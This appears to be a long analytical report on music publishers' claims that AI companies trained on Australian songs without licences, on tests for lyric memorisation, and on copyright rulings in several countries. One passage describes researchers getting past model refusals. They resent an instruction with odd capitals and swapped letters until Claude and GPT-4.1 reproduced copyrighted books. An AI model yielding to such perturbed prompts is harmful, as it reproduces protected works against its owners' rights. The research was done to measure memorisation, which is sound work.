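| Step | Evidence for the two DISCO datasets |
|---|---|
| Somebody lists the song | Documented for Minogue, Cave and many other Australians |
| An AI company downloads the list | Developers have downloaded the four datasets thousands of times, but nobody has identified a company that downloaded these two |
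| The company uses the links to download the audio | Tools for this exist, and using them breaks YouTube's terms of service, but there is no public record of who used them on these lists |
| The company trains a model on the audio | No public record |
| The company sells that model | No public record of a commercial model that used either list |

More is known about the use of one of the smaller datasets, which contains audio files of more than 100,000 songs from the Free Music Archive, a site that lets people listen for free but charges for commercial use. The Atlantic reports that Google has written about training models on the dataset and that Stability used some of its songs. When the archive's head, Hessel van Oorschot, wrote to complain, Google replied that "everyone benefits from a vibrant content ecosystem". Large companies therefore do use song collections shared among researchers,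 though an archive of free music is unlikely to include Minogue's hits.

Companies have reportedly used lists of YouTube links to train AI before. An earlier investigation by The Atlantic found at least 15.8 million YouTube videos in 13 or more datasets, and reported that Microsoft, Meta, Amazon, Nvidia and others had trained on these datasets. The Decoder's *Tech's data double standard* adds that Meta, Amazon and Nvidia said they respected creators and believed their use was lawful. It would be unsurprising if some company had also trained on LAION's songs.

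But Ahmed, Radonjic and Rabby, who made the Sleeping-DISCO dataset, doubted that many developers had used LAION-DISCO-12M. They wrote that developers had "poorly adopted" it because it was little more than links with limited labels, and that most serious teams gathered their own material instead. They had a reason to criticize LAION-DISCO-12M, since it was a rival to their own dataset. If they were right, few developers of music generators wanted the list Phelan picked.

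That would not clear the companies, because their private collections come from much the same sources. According to Ahmed, Radonjic and Rabby, large laboratories copy lyrics and song details from websites, then collect the audio from YouTube and elsewhere. They cite Jukebox, a music generator that OpenAI released in 2020. OpenAI built a private dataset for it of 1.2 million songs, with lyrics from LyricWiki, a site that has since closed.

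Some companies have described their training data in terms broad enough to cover Australian music. The Atlantic cites a 2024 court filing in which Suno, which generates songs from written prompts, said it had trained on "essentially all" music files of reasonable quality on the open internet. If that is accurate, the files probably included "Can't Get You Out of My Head". The Atlantic also reports that Google trained a model on 44 million tracks in 2022, more than three times as many as LAION lists.

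Google has been less specific about its recent music generator, Lyria 3. It said that it used material that it and YouTube had a right to use under their terms of service, agreements with partners and the law. According to CDM, when musicians sued, Google neither confirmed nor denied training on their uploads but argued that the terms of service allowed it. CDM took this as a confession, but a defendant can argue that an act would be lawful without admitting to it. If Google did train on YouTube's own files, it did not need LAION's links, and the dispute would be over whether uploading a recording counts as consent. The song's publisher might not have agreed even if the label that uploaded the recording had.

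Suno's filing is better evidence that a company has trained on Australian recordings than either DISCO dataset, because it is the company's own statement about its models. However, it does not identify individual songs.

### The 2025 dossier

ICMP had already made a broader accusation in September 2025, when it gave the American music magazine Billboard a dossier compiled over two years. In it, ICMP accused Google, Microsoft, Meta, OpenAI and X, among others, of training AI on copyrighted music. Phelan called this "the largest IP theft in human history" and said that tens of millions of works were "being infringed daily", according to The Fader's *AI models are stealing music at an unprecedented rate, new report claims* (2025). ICMP said it based the dossier on public registries, open collections of training material, leaks, research papers and work by independent AI experts.

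The most valuable items, if authentic, are private datasets that ICMP said showed the music generators Suno and Udio taking music from YouTube. Unlike a public list, these could connect a named company to particular files. The Decoder describes other evidence, including analyses suggesting that Meta trained its Llama 3 model on lyrics by The Weeknd and Ed Sheeran. The dossier also cites court filings in which music publishers allege that Anthropic's Claude reproduced hundreds of lyrics. Those filings come from ICMP's own side of the dispute, so they add detail but not independent support.

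ICMP also reported that chatbots had "admitted" to training on protected work. The Decoder considers such statements weak proof. A chatbot cannot look up its training data. It generates a plausible answer, so a leading question may well produce an admission whether or not the chatbot was trained on the work.

The dossier contains little evidence that Australian songs in particular were used to train AI. MusicRadar's *The largest intellectual property theft in human history* names the Beatles, Mariah Carey, The Weeknd, Beyoncé and Bob Dylan among the artists affected, but neither MusicRadar nor The Fader names an Australian artist.

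Of the accused companies, OpenAI declined to comment and Google, Mistral, Suno and Udio did not respond, according to AFP's *Top music body says AI firms guilty of 'wilful' copyright theft* (2025). American record labels were already suing Suno and Udio, and a company being sued has reasons to say nothing whether or not an accusation is true.

The Decoder reports that the scraped material carried labels for artist, genre and tempo. A company with files like these could tell a songwriter whether it had used a particular song, so it would struggle to argue that the transparency publishers demand is too complicated.

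### Where Gemini's lyrics could have come from

In October 2026 ICMP gave Guardian Australia material in which Gemini generated lyrics linked to Minogue, Cave and G Flip, a singer and drummer from Melbourne. Phelan had used this method in January 2025, when he posted a video that appeared to show the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek giving the lyrics of Taylor Swift's "Love Story" and two other hits, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Is DeepSeek training its AI on copyrighted music without permission?*.

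The IBTimes UK account of the Gemini material does not give the prompts, the model version or the number of songs, or indicate whether Gemini could search the web. It also includes no reply from Google. Without those details, the lyrics have at least three possible explanations.

Gemini may have memorised the lyrics of Australian songs. A language model learns by repeatedly predicting the next word of its training text. If a lyric appears on hundreds of websites, the model is trained on it many times and may become able to continue it word for word. If Gemini memorised a lyric, Google did train it on that lyric, though possibly from a news article or a fan page. Memorisation also matters legally, because a German court has treated lyrics that a model memorised as copies.

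Alternatively, Gemini may have found the lyrics on the web while writing its answer. Songwriters could still object to Gemini displaying their words, but the answer would not be evidence that it was trained on the lyrics.

The third possibility is that a chatbot takes lyrics from a licensed supplier. Google already displays lyrics in its search results under deals with suppliers such as LyricFind, and a chatbot could use the same source. Publishers might then already receive royalties for the display, although a licence to show lyrics beside search results would not necessarily cover a chatbot, let alone training.

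### A test that would separate the causes

A better test would use Gemini through Google's developer API, which lets the tester choose the exact version and turn off web search. The tester would ask for the lyrics of a few hundred songs, including obscure album tracks, because results for three famous artists are weak evidence about the rest of Australian music. Each prompt would contain only the title and the artist, because a model given a verse and a chorus can repeat the chorus from the prompt without having memorised anything.

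The test also needs control songs that came out after the model's training cutoff, the date after which its training data contains nothing new. New releases by Minogue, Cave and G Flip would be ideal because they match the older songs in style. A model cannot have memorised them, so any success with them must have another cause. If Gemini had only one source of lyrics, the results would follow one of these patterns:

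| Source of the lyrics | Older songs, web search off | New songs, web search off | New songs, web search on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | Correct for some songs | Wrong or missing | Wrong or missing |
| Web search | Wrong or missing | Wrong or missing | Correct |
| Licensed lyrics database | Correct | Correct | Correct |

The last row assumes that the database stays connected when web search is off. The tester could score each answer by measuring the longest run of words that matches the real lyric. Love songs share many phrases, so some short matches will occur by chance. The control songs would show how long those matches usually are.

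Even this test could not show whether Google had trained on a licensed or unlicensed copy of a lyric. If Gemini repeated a distinctive mistake, such as a mishearing, that appears on only one lyrics site, that site would be the likely source. Otherwise, only Google's own records could show which copy it used.

### What researchers have extracted from models

Researchers have carried out parts of such a test. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond English*, asked seven models for the lyrics of popular songs in English, French, Chinese and Korean. Their prompt gave only the title and the singer. These are the results for English songs with English prompts:

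| Model | Refused | Average longest match, in words | Longest match for any song, in words |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (OpenAI) | 100% | 2 | 4 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku (Anthropic) | 100% | 2 | 7 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo (OpenAI) | 94% | 4 | 42 |
| Gemini 2.0 (Google) | 16% | 27 | 85 |
| Llama 3 70B (Meta) | 0% | 26 | 76 |
| Mixtral 8x7B (Mistral) | 0% | 17 | 59 |
| Mistral 7B (Mistral) | 2% | 12 | 57 |

A run of 85 matching words is far too long for chance, so the Gemini result makes ICMP's demonstration believable. Chen and colleagues did not divide their songs by release date, so they cannot rule out other sources by comparing older songs with new ones. GPT-4o may have memorised as many lyrics as Gemini but refused to reproduce them because its rules were stricter. Phelan's choice of Gemini may therefore be better evidence about Google's filters than about whether Google trained on more lyrics than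 its rivals.

The models also made lyrics up. Chen and colleagues used GPT-4o to check the output and estimated that 23 per cent of Gemini 2.0's output for English songs was invented, compared with 86 per cent for Korean songs. When they asked Claude 3.5 Haiku in Chinese for Korean lyrics, it usually complied, but the text barely matched the real songs. Because a model may have invented a convincing verse in Nick Cave's style, a demonstration has to compare the output with the actual lyric.

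There is more evidence on books, which are so long that a model could practically never reproduce one by coincidence. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, tested four commercial models in August and September 2025. They gave each model the opening words of a book and told it to continue the text exactly. If the reply was close enough to the original, they kept asking for more until the model refused, the model reached an ending, or they had made the allotted number of requests. They then measured how much of the book the model had reproduced nearly word for word, counting only long passages.

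The researchers recovered 76.8 per cent of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and 70.3 per cent from xAI's Grok 3 just by asking. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 did not comply at first, so the researchers sent many versions of the instruction, with odd capitals and swapped letters, until one worked. Claude produced 95.8 per cent of the book after 258 attempts. GPT-4.1 took 5,179 attempts and produced 4 per cent, stopping at the end of the first chapter.

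*Harry Potter* is an extreme case. The researchers tried eleven books still in copyright, chosen mostly because earlier work had found that another model had memorised them heavily, and most of their experiments recovered no more than 10 per cent. That earlier work, *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper and colleagues, 2025), tested 14 models on 200 books. Anyone can download and run these models, so Cooper and colleagues controlled the whole system and could rule out web search as an explanation. Most of the models had not memorised most of the books, even in part, but Llama 3.1 70B had memorised a few almost completely.

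If songs follow the same pattern, a model will have memorised the words of "Can't Get You Out of My Head" long before those of a little-known Australian band's songs, even if it trained on both. Gemini's failure to produce a songwriter's lyrics is therefore almost no evidence that Google did not use them. Songwriters with the least bargaining power are also the least likely to be able to prove copying this way.

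All these models were at least a year old when ICMP made its Australian claims. The research makes memorisation a likely explanation for what ICMP saw, but it does not measure how many Australian lyrics the October 2026 version of Gemini could produce.

### Why lyrics say little about recordings

Lyrics circulate as text on websites, in reviews and on social media, so a company can train a chatbot on them without using the recording. If Gemini had memorised every word of "Into My Arms", that would support the publishers' complaint about the lyrics but would not show that Google had used the band's recording, or even the melody.

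Phelan's two pieces of evidence do not support each other. LAION-DISCO-12M contains links to recordings but no lyrics, so Gemini's ability to produce lyrics does not suggest that Google used the dataset.

Even when a music generator reproduces a song's lyrics, it may not have trained on the recording. In November 2025 a pair of ice dancers competed to an AI-generated song that included recognisable lines from the New Radicals' 1998 hit "You Get What You Give". The music was different, in the style of Bon Jovi. The Atlantic wrote that the generator had probably trained on the original song, but it could have learned those lines from text alone.

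Evidence about recordings has to come from the music itself. The record labels suing Suno supplied dozens of generated tracks that they say resemble famous recordings. One, titled "Thriller", came from a prompt that listed styles such as funk and Motown and included "king of pop" but did not name Michael Jackson. A Suno spokesperson pointed The Atlantic to a post in which the company's chief product officer wrote that reproductions of training data "should not happen". The Atlantic names five of the songs these tracks resemble, and none is Australian. ICMP's reported Australian examples were all lyrics, so they included no generated melody to compare with one of Minogue's or Cave's.

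## Court rulings on whether unlicensed training is unlawful

Whether an AI company breaks the law by copying a song without a licence to train a model depends largely on where it makes the copy. For the biggest models, that has usually been the United States, where judges disagree about whether such copying is lawful. A court in Munich has twice ruled for songwriters. No Australian court appears to have ruled on the question.

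### Larceny and infringement

To prove larceny in New South Wales, a prosecutor must show that the accused took and carried away someone else's property without consent and meant to deprive the owner of it permanently. Other states call the crime theft or stealing and have broadly similar requirements. Copying a song does not deprive the songwriter of anything in that sense. Copyright is personal property under section 196 of the Copyright Act 1968, but copying a song does not transfer the copyright to the copier.

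Copyright infringement is normally a civil wrong. The owner has to show that someone without a licence did an act the law reserves to the owner, such as reproducing the song. The owner doesn't have to prove dishonesty or permanent loss, so infringement is easier to prove than larceny. A court can order the infringer to stop and to pay damages or hand over profits, and can add further damages if the infringement was flagrant. Some infringement is also criminal. Under section 132AC, infringement on a commercial scale that substantially harms the owner carries up to five years in prison.

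In September 2025, AFP quoted Phelan making the more exact accusation of "wilful, commercial-scale copyright infringement". American publishers suing Anthropic wrote in their complaint, "In layman's terms, it's theft," according to Music Business Worldwide's *Music publishers file amended lyrics lawsuit against Anthropic* (2026). The phrase "in layman's terms" implies that a lawyer would call it something else. The United States Supreme Court also distinguished infringement from theft in *Dowling v. United States* (1985), a case about bootleg Elvis Presley records. It held that a federal law on transporting stolen goods did not cover the records merely because they infringed copyright, since an infringer does not wholly deprive the owner of the copyright's use.

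"Legitimise" is a more accurate word than "larceny", because an exception for AI training would legalise some copying that now infringes copyright. It could do so only for copying done in Australia.

### Copies made in American data centres

Under section 36 of the Copyright Act, a person infringes the copyright in a song by doing an act reserved to the copyright owner "in Australia", or by authorising someone else to do it there. Section 101 applies the same limit to recordings. A developer that copies "Can't Get You Out of My Head" onto a server in Virginia to train a model does not ordinarily infringe Australian copyright, even if it later sells the model to Australians.

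An Australian songwriter's position therefore depends on what the company did and where:

| Act | Place | Songwriter's position |
|---|---|---|
| Copying a song for training | United States | A claim under American law, which the fair use defence may defeat |
| Copying a song for training | Australia | A claim under the Copyright Act, with no obvious exception for a commercial developer |
| Offering a model trained abroad | Australia | Unresolved, though an English judge rejected a similar claim |
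| Showing a user a substantial part of the lyrics | Australia | A plausible claim under the Copyright Act, wherever the training took place |

American copyright law protects Australian songs, so their owners can sue in the United States over songs already used there. Foreign owners do not have to register a song before suing, but in most cases they can claim fixed "statutory" damages only if they registered it before the infringement. The American publishers are seeking statutory damages of up to $150,000 a work. A songwriter who had never registered a song would have to prove a loss or identify the company's profits from it, which is hard when the song was one of millions.

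Suing in Australia over copying done in the United States would be harder still. In *Potter v Broken Hill* (1906), the High Court of Australia ruled that a Victorian court could not decide whether someone had infringed a New South Wales patent. Lawyers dispute whether the same reasoning covers foreign copyright. In *Lucasfilm v Ainsworth* (2011), the United Kingdom's Supreme Court allowed a claim over American copyright to proceed in England, but Australian judges do not have to follow that decision.

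The Delhi High Court took a broader view of territory in July 2026, in a claim by the Indian news agency ANI against OpenAI. OpenAI argued that Indian courts could not rule on the training because its servers were abroad. According to Remfry & Sagar's *ANI v. OpenAI* (2026), the court called storage on American servers the "terminal link" in a chain that included getting the articles from India and answering users there. It worried that infringers could otherwise escape Indian law by moving that link overseas. An Australian judge might find the argument attractive, since it addresses the songwriters' main difficulty. But the Delhi court has not decided whether the training was unlawful. It ruled that it could hear the case and refused ANI a temporary order.

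*Artists eye class action over AI copyright 'theft'* (The Queenslander, November 2026) reported calls for Australian artists to consider legal action against AI firms. Artists who sued under the Copyright Act would need to identify an infringing act in Australia, such as a chatbot showing lyrics to a user in Brisbane. Parliament's decision on whether to pass a copyright exception has little effect on past training abroad, because it would neither excuse copying in California nor give songwriters a claim over it.

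### The AI companies' defence

Jeffrey Bleich of Anthropic told the parliamentary committee that people could view and study online information, and that training was essentially the same activity, according to IBTimes UK. OpenAI makes a more technical version of this argument in Deutschlandfunk's German radio report *ChatGPT-Firma geht gegen Urteil zu Nutzung von Liedtexten* (2026). It says its models do not store copies of training data that anyone can simply call up, but learn statistical relationships across very large datasets and use them to generate something new.

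If that is right, a model learns from songs much as a young songwriter does, by picking up how choruses repeat, which words rhyme and what a murder ballad usually contains. Copyright protects a particular lyric or melody but not these patterns, and the companies argue that a model which produces no such lyric or melody has taken nothing that belongs to the songwriter.

Training an AI model requires copying works, and being able to see something online does not give anyone a general right to copy it. AI companies therefore need a legal justification for the copies, and in the United States they rely on fair use. The Rio Times' *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (2026) lists the four factors that judges weigh: the purpose of the use, the nature of the original work, how much the user took, and the effect on the market for the original.

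Anthropic says it uses lyrics to help Claude understand human language, so that people can use Claude in science, business and education, whereas songwriters wrote the lyrics for people to sing and hear. American lawyers call a use "transformative" when it serves a new purpose of this kind. Anthropic's lawyer Sonal Mehta also told a court in October 2026 that AI had not reduced demand for the publishers' lyrics and that the publishers could not point to a specific instance of harm, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic, music publishers square off on ‘fair use’ defence*. Mehta added that Universal Music Group, one of the companies suing, had called AI "overwhelmingly a net positive" for the music industry.

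OpenAI's Adam Cohen made the policy case for fair use to the Australian inquiry. According to UA.News, Cohen says fair use protects the development of new technologies, and that OpenAI signs agreements over some material anyway. This argument explains why the companies want something like fair use in Australia, but it is not a defence under current Australian law.

### Lawful books and pirated books

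The companies' best-known victory is *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a suit by book authors that Judge William Alsup decided in San Francisco in June 2025. To build a central library, Anthropic had downloaded pirated books, including at least five million copies from the site Library Genesis. It had also bought used printed books in bulk, cut off their bindings and scanned the pages.

Alsup treated training and keeping a library as separate uses. He found that training was fair use, calling it "quintessentially transformative" and comparing Claude to a reader who hopes to become a writer, according to Mondaq's *Bartz v. Anthropic PBC*. Scanning the purchased books was also fair use, because Anthropic had paid for them and only changed their format. But he ruled that keeping pirated copies in a permanent library was not fair use. Anthropic could have bought those books, and it kept some of them even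 after deciding not to train on them.

Alsup did not decide whether a company may pirate a book purely to train on it, as Sher Tremonte's *A $1.5 Billion Warning* (2026) points out. His ruling therefore does not establish that a company may train on whatever it can download. Anthropic settled the claims over the pirated copies, and the court approved the settlement on 20 July 2026, but the settlement does not establish that training was unlawful.

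The distinction matters for songs because AI companies rarely buy them the way Anthropic bought its used books. A developer that downloads music from YouTube against the site's terms, or copies lyrics from a website that has paid to display them, is in a weaker legal position than one that buys the albums. Music owners rely on this point in newer lawsuits. The owners of 274 songs recorded by Elvis Presley sued Anthropic in October 2026, alleging that it had put lyrics into a permanent library and that keeping them there infringed copyright, separately from any training. Fox Rothschild's *All Shook Up* (2026) notes that the owners also want the court to order the destruction of copies held in the model.

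Two other American rulings depended on harm to the market. Two days after *Bartz*, Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta against thirteen authors because they had offered no meaningful evidence that output from its models would flood the market for their books. He limited the ruling to those authors and wrote that companies would generally need to pay for such copying. He also rejected the argument that the authors had lost income from licensing their books for training.

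On 29 September 2026 the Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit ruled against ROSS Intelligence, a start-up that had trained a legal search tool on 2,243 case summaries from Westlaw, a rival's legal database. Legal 500's *Third Circuit Ruling In AI Copyright Lawsuit Rejects Fair Use Defense* (2026) describes the ruling as apparently the first on AI training from a federal appeals court. The judges found harm to a developing market for licensing the summaries as training data. That finding helps music publishers, who argue that unlicensed training undercuts their licences. But the court noted that ROSS's tool could not generate new text, and distinguished it from generative AI. The ruling also does not bind the California courts where most of the music cases against Anthropic are under way.

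### The publishers' case against Anthropic

Concord, Universal Music Publishing Group and ABKCO sued Anthropic in October 2023 over about 500 songs, including some by the Rolling Stones and Beyoncé. They say that Anthropic copied the lyrics to train Claude and that Claude then reproduced them for users. The case differs from *Bartz*, in which the authors did not claim that Claude gave users copies of their books.

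Neither the publishers nor Anthropic has won on whether unlicensed training is unlawful. In January 2025 Anthropic agreed to keep its "guardrails", the controls meant to stop Claude from reproducing lyrics. Two months later Judge Eumi Lee refused to ban training on the publishers' lyrics while the case continued. Lee found the request too broad and said the publishers had not shown irreparable harm. Engadget's *Anthropic might get to use Universal Music Group's lyrics after all* quotes her as saying that they were asking her to "define the contours of a licensing market for AI training" before anyone had settled whether the training was fair use.

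The publishers filed a longer complaint in July 2026, drawing on Anthropic's internal records. They allege that a co-founder asked Claude for the lyrics of Bob Dylan's "Desolation Row", and that the company chose a web-page processing tool that stripped out copyright notices. They also say that when someone asked Claude to write a song about the death of Buddy Holly, it returned the words of "American Pie". If they prove that, the "study" comparison fails for that song, because a student who submitted those words as their own song would be copying. Anthropic could reply that such failures are rare and that guardrails deal with them, but that would not settle whether the training was lawful.

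At a hearing on 21 October 2026, the publishers tried to supply the evidence of market harm that Chhabria had found missing in the Meta case. Their lawyer said that Claude had received nearly 120,000 requests for new lyrics in six months. *Pryor Cashman Continues To Support Creative Community In AI Copyright Case* (Weigensberg, 2026) describes an earlier brief in which trade bodies supporting the publishers argued more broadly that AI songs can take royalties from human ones even when they do not resemble any particular song. The requests show that people want lyrics from a chatbot, but not how many of those people would otherwise have paid a songwriter.

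Law360 reported in *Anthropic's Lyric 'Mash Up' May Be Fair Use, Judge Says* that Lee questioned whether Claude's lyrics threatened the market for the publishers' songs and appeared open to the view that "mash-up" lyrics could be fair use. Nine days later she sounded less receptive, calling Anthropic's fair use arguments "slippery" and complaining that she could not get clear answers about the kinds of output at issue, according to *'I Can't Get An Answer'* (Atkins, 2026). Remarks at hearings are a poor guide to a judgment, and Lee had issued no reported decision on fair use by early December.

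The same publishers filed a second suit in January 2026, covering more than 20,000 songs, over the alleged downloading of lyrics from pirate libraries. A California judge dismissed those claims on 4 November but let the publishers amend their complaint (Atkins 2026, *Anthropic And CEO Beat Lyric Infringement Claims, For Now*). Sony Music Publishing and Warner Chappell have brought their own case over lyrics and sheet music. Anthropic told ChannelNews that this was the third suit from the same lawyers to recycle allegations already before the courts (*Sony And Warner Sue Anthropic Over Alleged Music Piracy*).

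### The Munich rulings on songs

Songwriters have done better in Germany. GEMA, the country's counterpart to APRA AMCOS, sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine German songs, including Herbert Grönemeyer's "Männer". ChatGPT returned long passages almost word for word in response to prompts as simple as a request for a named song's lyrics. OpenAI accepted that it had trained GPT-4 and GPT-4o on the lyrics, so GEMA did not have to show where the words came from, which is a problem for ICMP with Gemini.

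In November 2025 the Munich Regional Court ruled largely for GEMA against OpenAI. OpenAI had argued that its models contained only statistical patterns and that users were responsible for the output they prompted. The court held that a lyric fixed in a model as numbers is still a copy if simple prompts can reproduce it recognisably. GEMA did not have to show which numbers held which line, according to Mondaq's *The Historic Ruling Of The Regional Court In Munich*. The court also held OpenAI responsible for the output because it had designed and trained the models.

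OpenAI relied on the text and data mining exception in European law. The judges held that the exception covers copying for temporary analysis but not a lasting copy inside a model, as Mondaq's *AI Training Meets Copyright Law* explains. This reasoning does not help a songwriter whose lyric was used to train a model that cannot reproduce it.

GEMA won again on 31 July 2026, against the music generator Suno. The case covered six compositions, including "Atemlos durch die Nacht", but not their recordings. The court found that Suno had taken the songs from YouTube by bypassing download restrictions, and that the model had memorised them. The judges compared the model to an MP3 file, which also discards some of the original sound, according to The Freelance's *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (2026).

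Most strikingly for Australians, Munich Regional Court I's *Final Judgment of 31 July 2026* (2026) forbids Suno to copy the songs in the United States for training, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each breach. Bristows' *GEMA v Suno* (2026) calls it the first European ruling that training entirely outside the EU can lead to German copyright liability. That description is a little loose, because the court applied American law to the American copying. It found that German legislation on collecting societies let GEMA bring the claim in Germany, then worked through the fair use factors itself. JUVE Patent reports that the court distinguished *Bartz* and the Meta case because simple prompts made Suno produce music substantially similar to the originals.

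An Australian court would need a comparable basis to hear such a claim, and American judges may read their own law differently. Neither German ruling is final. OpenAI's appeal is before the Munich Court of Appeal, according to Reed Smith's *GEMA notches a second transatlantic AI copyright win in Germany* (2026), and Suno has said it is considering an appeal.

A legal adviser to the EU's highest court has since taken a view of training that favours the companies. Like Company, a Hungarian website operator, had sued Google over Gemini's use of its news articles. In a non-binding opinion of 3 November 2026, Advocate General Maciej Szpunar found no evidence that Google had trained on the articles and advised the court not to answer the questions about training. He still gave his own view, which was that the European exception generally allows training unless the owner has opted out, according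 to the Society for Computers & Law's *Advocate General gives opinion on AI chatbots using online news articles*.

*Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (Szpunar, 2026) described some of its views on these hypothetical questions as provisional. If the court agrees with Szpunar, GEMA could still argue that a memorised lyric goes beyond the exception, or that Suno had no lawful access to the songs. *Setback for Google as EU court adviser warns AI chatbot may breach* (Landauro and Foo, 2026) predicted a ruling in the coming months. A ruling for Google would not give AI companies a defence in Australia, which has no such exception.

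### Whether a model is an infringing copy

If a model is itself an unlawful copy, an owner might be able to stop a company from offering it locally, wherever the training took place. The photo agency Getty Images tried this in England against Stability AI, whose image generator Stable Diffusion had trained on Getty's pictures. Stability did not deny the copying but said none of it had happened in the United Kingdom. Getty suspected that staff there might have made copies. Mondaq's *Getty Images vs. Stability AI* reports that Getty dropped its claim about copying in the United Kingdom after Stability's witnesses testified that all training had run on foreign servers.

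In November 2025 the High Court rejected Getty's remaining copyright argument, that Stable Diffusion was an "infringing copy" because nobody could have made the model without copying the pictures. The court accepted that something intangible, such as a model, could be an "article" under the British legislation. But an article is not an infringing copy if it has never contained a copy, and Getty had conceded that Stable Diffusion never had, according to Taylor Wessing (2026). The judge treated the question of whether the model was an infringing copy as separate from whether making it involved unlawful copying.

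The English and German rulings reach opposite results, and The Freelance sees a direct contradiction between them, but Getty's concession accounts for part of the difference. The Munich judges considered lyrics and music that the models could reproduce. An English judge with similar evidence might have found that a model contained a copy. Getty has taken its argument to the Court of Appeal, which has not yet ruled.

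Australian publishers could instead rely on sections 37 and 38 of the Copyright Act, which restrict importing and selling an "article" if making it in Australia would have infringed copyright and the importer or seller knew or should have known this. Those sections do not use the phrase "infringing copy", on which Getty's claim failed. A publisher would still have to persuade a judge that making a model, and not just copying songs to train it, is an infringement. It would also have to show that the defendant had imported something. A model that an Australian business downloads might qualify, but a chatbot that stays on an overseas server is harder to describe as an import.

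### Whether American lawsuits explain the lobbying

Phelan told Guardian Australia that AI companies see legislation as a way to find "a place to do business without licences", and that American litigation could be one reason. The companies do face legal risk in the United States. Several large publishers are suing Anthropic, trial judges have disagreed about market harm, and the first appeals court to rule decided against the developer. In September 2026 OpenAI asked a New York court to rule that training on news articles was fair use, and two months later The Rio Times found no decision.

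An Australian exception would not protect the companies from these lawsuits, which concern past copying governed by American law. It could reduce their risk only for future models, and only if they moved the copying to Australia. Internal documents linking the Australian request to the American cases would support Phelan's explanation, as would plans to send the legally riskiest material, such as lyrics and pirated books, to Australia while ordinary training stayed in the United States. Nobody has published evidence of either.

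The timing of the lobbying does little to support Phelan's argument. If fear of losing in court drove the lobbying, companies should have lobbied more after defeats and less after victories. But Scott Farquhar revived the call for an Australian exception in July 2025, a month after Alsup and Chhabria ruled for Anthropic and Meta. Anthropic was pressing for a change in Australia by July 2026, before the Third Circuit's ruling, though the publishers' lawsuits were already under way.

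The companies' building plans offer a simpler explanation. *Australia AI copyright fight* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes Anthropic and other firms offering billions of dollars' worth of data centres while seeking a copyright carve-out. *AI companies' pitch of creatives-focused fund faces pushback in copyright law impasse* (So, 2026) reports that Anthropic wanted to be able to train legally in Australia before its stock exchange listing. A company with these plans would need permission to copy in Australia even if it won every case in America, because the American fair use defence does not apply there.

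Both motives could be at work, since a firm worried about American judges has more reason to build elsewhere. Evidence from other countries could help to tell them apart. Digital Trends reports that technology companies have asked dozens of governments to relax their copyright rules. If the companies pushed just as hard where they had no plans to train models, data centres would not explain the campaign, and Phelan's account would look stronger.

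## Treaties, the Constitution and what other countries have done

AI companies that want to copy songs in Australia without the owners' permission need Parliament to change the law. Opponents say the leaked schemes would breach treaties and might take property in a way the Constitution forbids. ICMP adds that no other country has recently introduced anything similar. The constitutional objection, if right, is the most powerful of the three, because the High Court can strike down a law that breaches the Constitution, while only another government can bring a case over a broken treaty.

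### Whether an opt-out is a formality

The main treaty is the Berne Convention of 1886, which protects songs and other authors' works but not recordings. Article 9 gives authors the exclusive right to authorise reproduction of their work "in any manner or form". TRIPS, the intellectual property agreement of the World Trade Organization (WTO), incorporates most of Berne and lets governments enforce it through the WTO's dispute system. Australia has further obligations under the WIPO Copyright Treaty, which updated Berne for the internet, and under its free trade agreement with the United States.

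Copyright owners have claimed a breach of these treaties more often than they have explained it. Independent music publishers and other owners said in IMPF's *International and Australian Rightsholder Letter to Prime Minister* (2026), sent in July, that the AI companies' preferred scheme was incompatible with the exclusive right to authorise copying. The Australian Society of Authors (2025) had already told the Productivity Commission that an exception would break Australia's treaty obligations. The signatories of the letter that News/Media Alliance released in October alleged a "clear violation" of four agreements. They mentioned the test for lawful exceptions but did not apply it.

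The simplest treaty argument concerns Article 5(2) of Berne, under which the enjoyment and exercise of an author's rights may not depend on "any formality", such as registering a song or printing a copyright notice. Before the United States joined Berne in 1989, an American songwriter could lose copyright altogether if the publisher left the notice off the sheet music. An opt-out looks similar because, according to Information Age's *Government's secret AI copyright proposals exposed*, artists would have to "digitally protect" their work under either Australian option to keep it out of training. A songwriter who did nothing would still own the copyright but could no longer use it to refuse AI training.

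The European Union's highest court accepted an argument of this kind in *Soulier and Doke* (2016). French law let a collecting society license digital editions of out-of-print books unless the author objected within six months of the book's entry in a public database. The court ruled against the scheme, partly because it did not ensure that authors learned of the planned use of their books. The court also cited Berne's ban on formalities when explaining how freely authors must be able to withdraw.

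The government's best reply is that Berne allows some exceptions with no opt-out. If an exception for AI training would be lawful without an opt-out, adding one leaves owners better off than the treaty requires. Berne also includes an opt-out in Article 10bis, which allows a country to let newspapers reprint one another's articles on current economic, political or religious topics unless the publisher has expressly reserved the rights. But if the AI training exception would not be lawful without the opt-out, a duty to protect a song digitally is hard to tell apart from a duty to register it.

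### Applying the three-step test

Exceptions to copyright must pass what lawyers call the three-step test, which comes from Article 9(2) of Berne and appears with small changes in TRIPS, the WIPO Copyright Treaty and the American trade agreement. An exception must be confined to "certain special cases", must not conflict with a normal exploitation of the work, and must not unreasonably prejudice the owner's legitimate interests. An exception that fails any one of these steps puts a country in breach.

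The most detailed guide to the test is a WTO panel's 2000 decision on American copyright law. The law let many bars, restaurants and shops play songs from the radio without paying songwriters. The EU complained, and the panel found that this exemption failed all three steps.

The panel said that "certain special cases" means an exception must be clearly defined and narrow in scope and reach. The American exemption could cover roughly 70 per cent of restaurants and bars, which was far too many. Parliament could define AI training clearly enough, but a rule that let a whole industry copy every unprotected song, book and photograph would not be narrow. The government could answer that companies could copy for only one purpose and would gain no right to play or sell the songs. Its answer would be stronger if it narrowed the rule further, for example by excluding models that generate music.

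To decide whether an exception conflicted with **normal exploitation**, the panel asked whether the free use competed with the ways owners ordinarily earn money from a work, including in markets likely to become important. An owner's ability to charge for a use was not enough to show a conflict, because every exception would then fail. But publishers can point to existing AI licences and to the ROSS case, in which an American appeals court recognised a developing market for training data.

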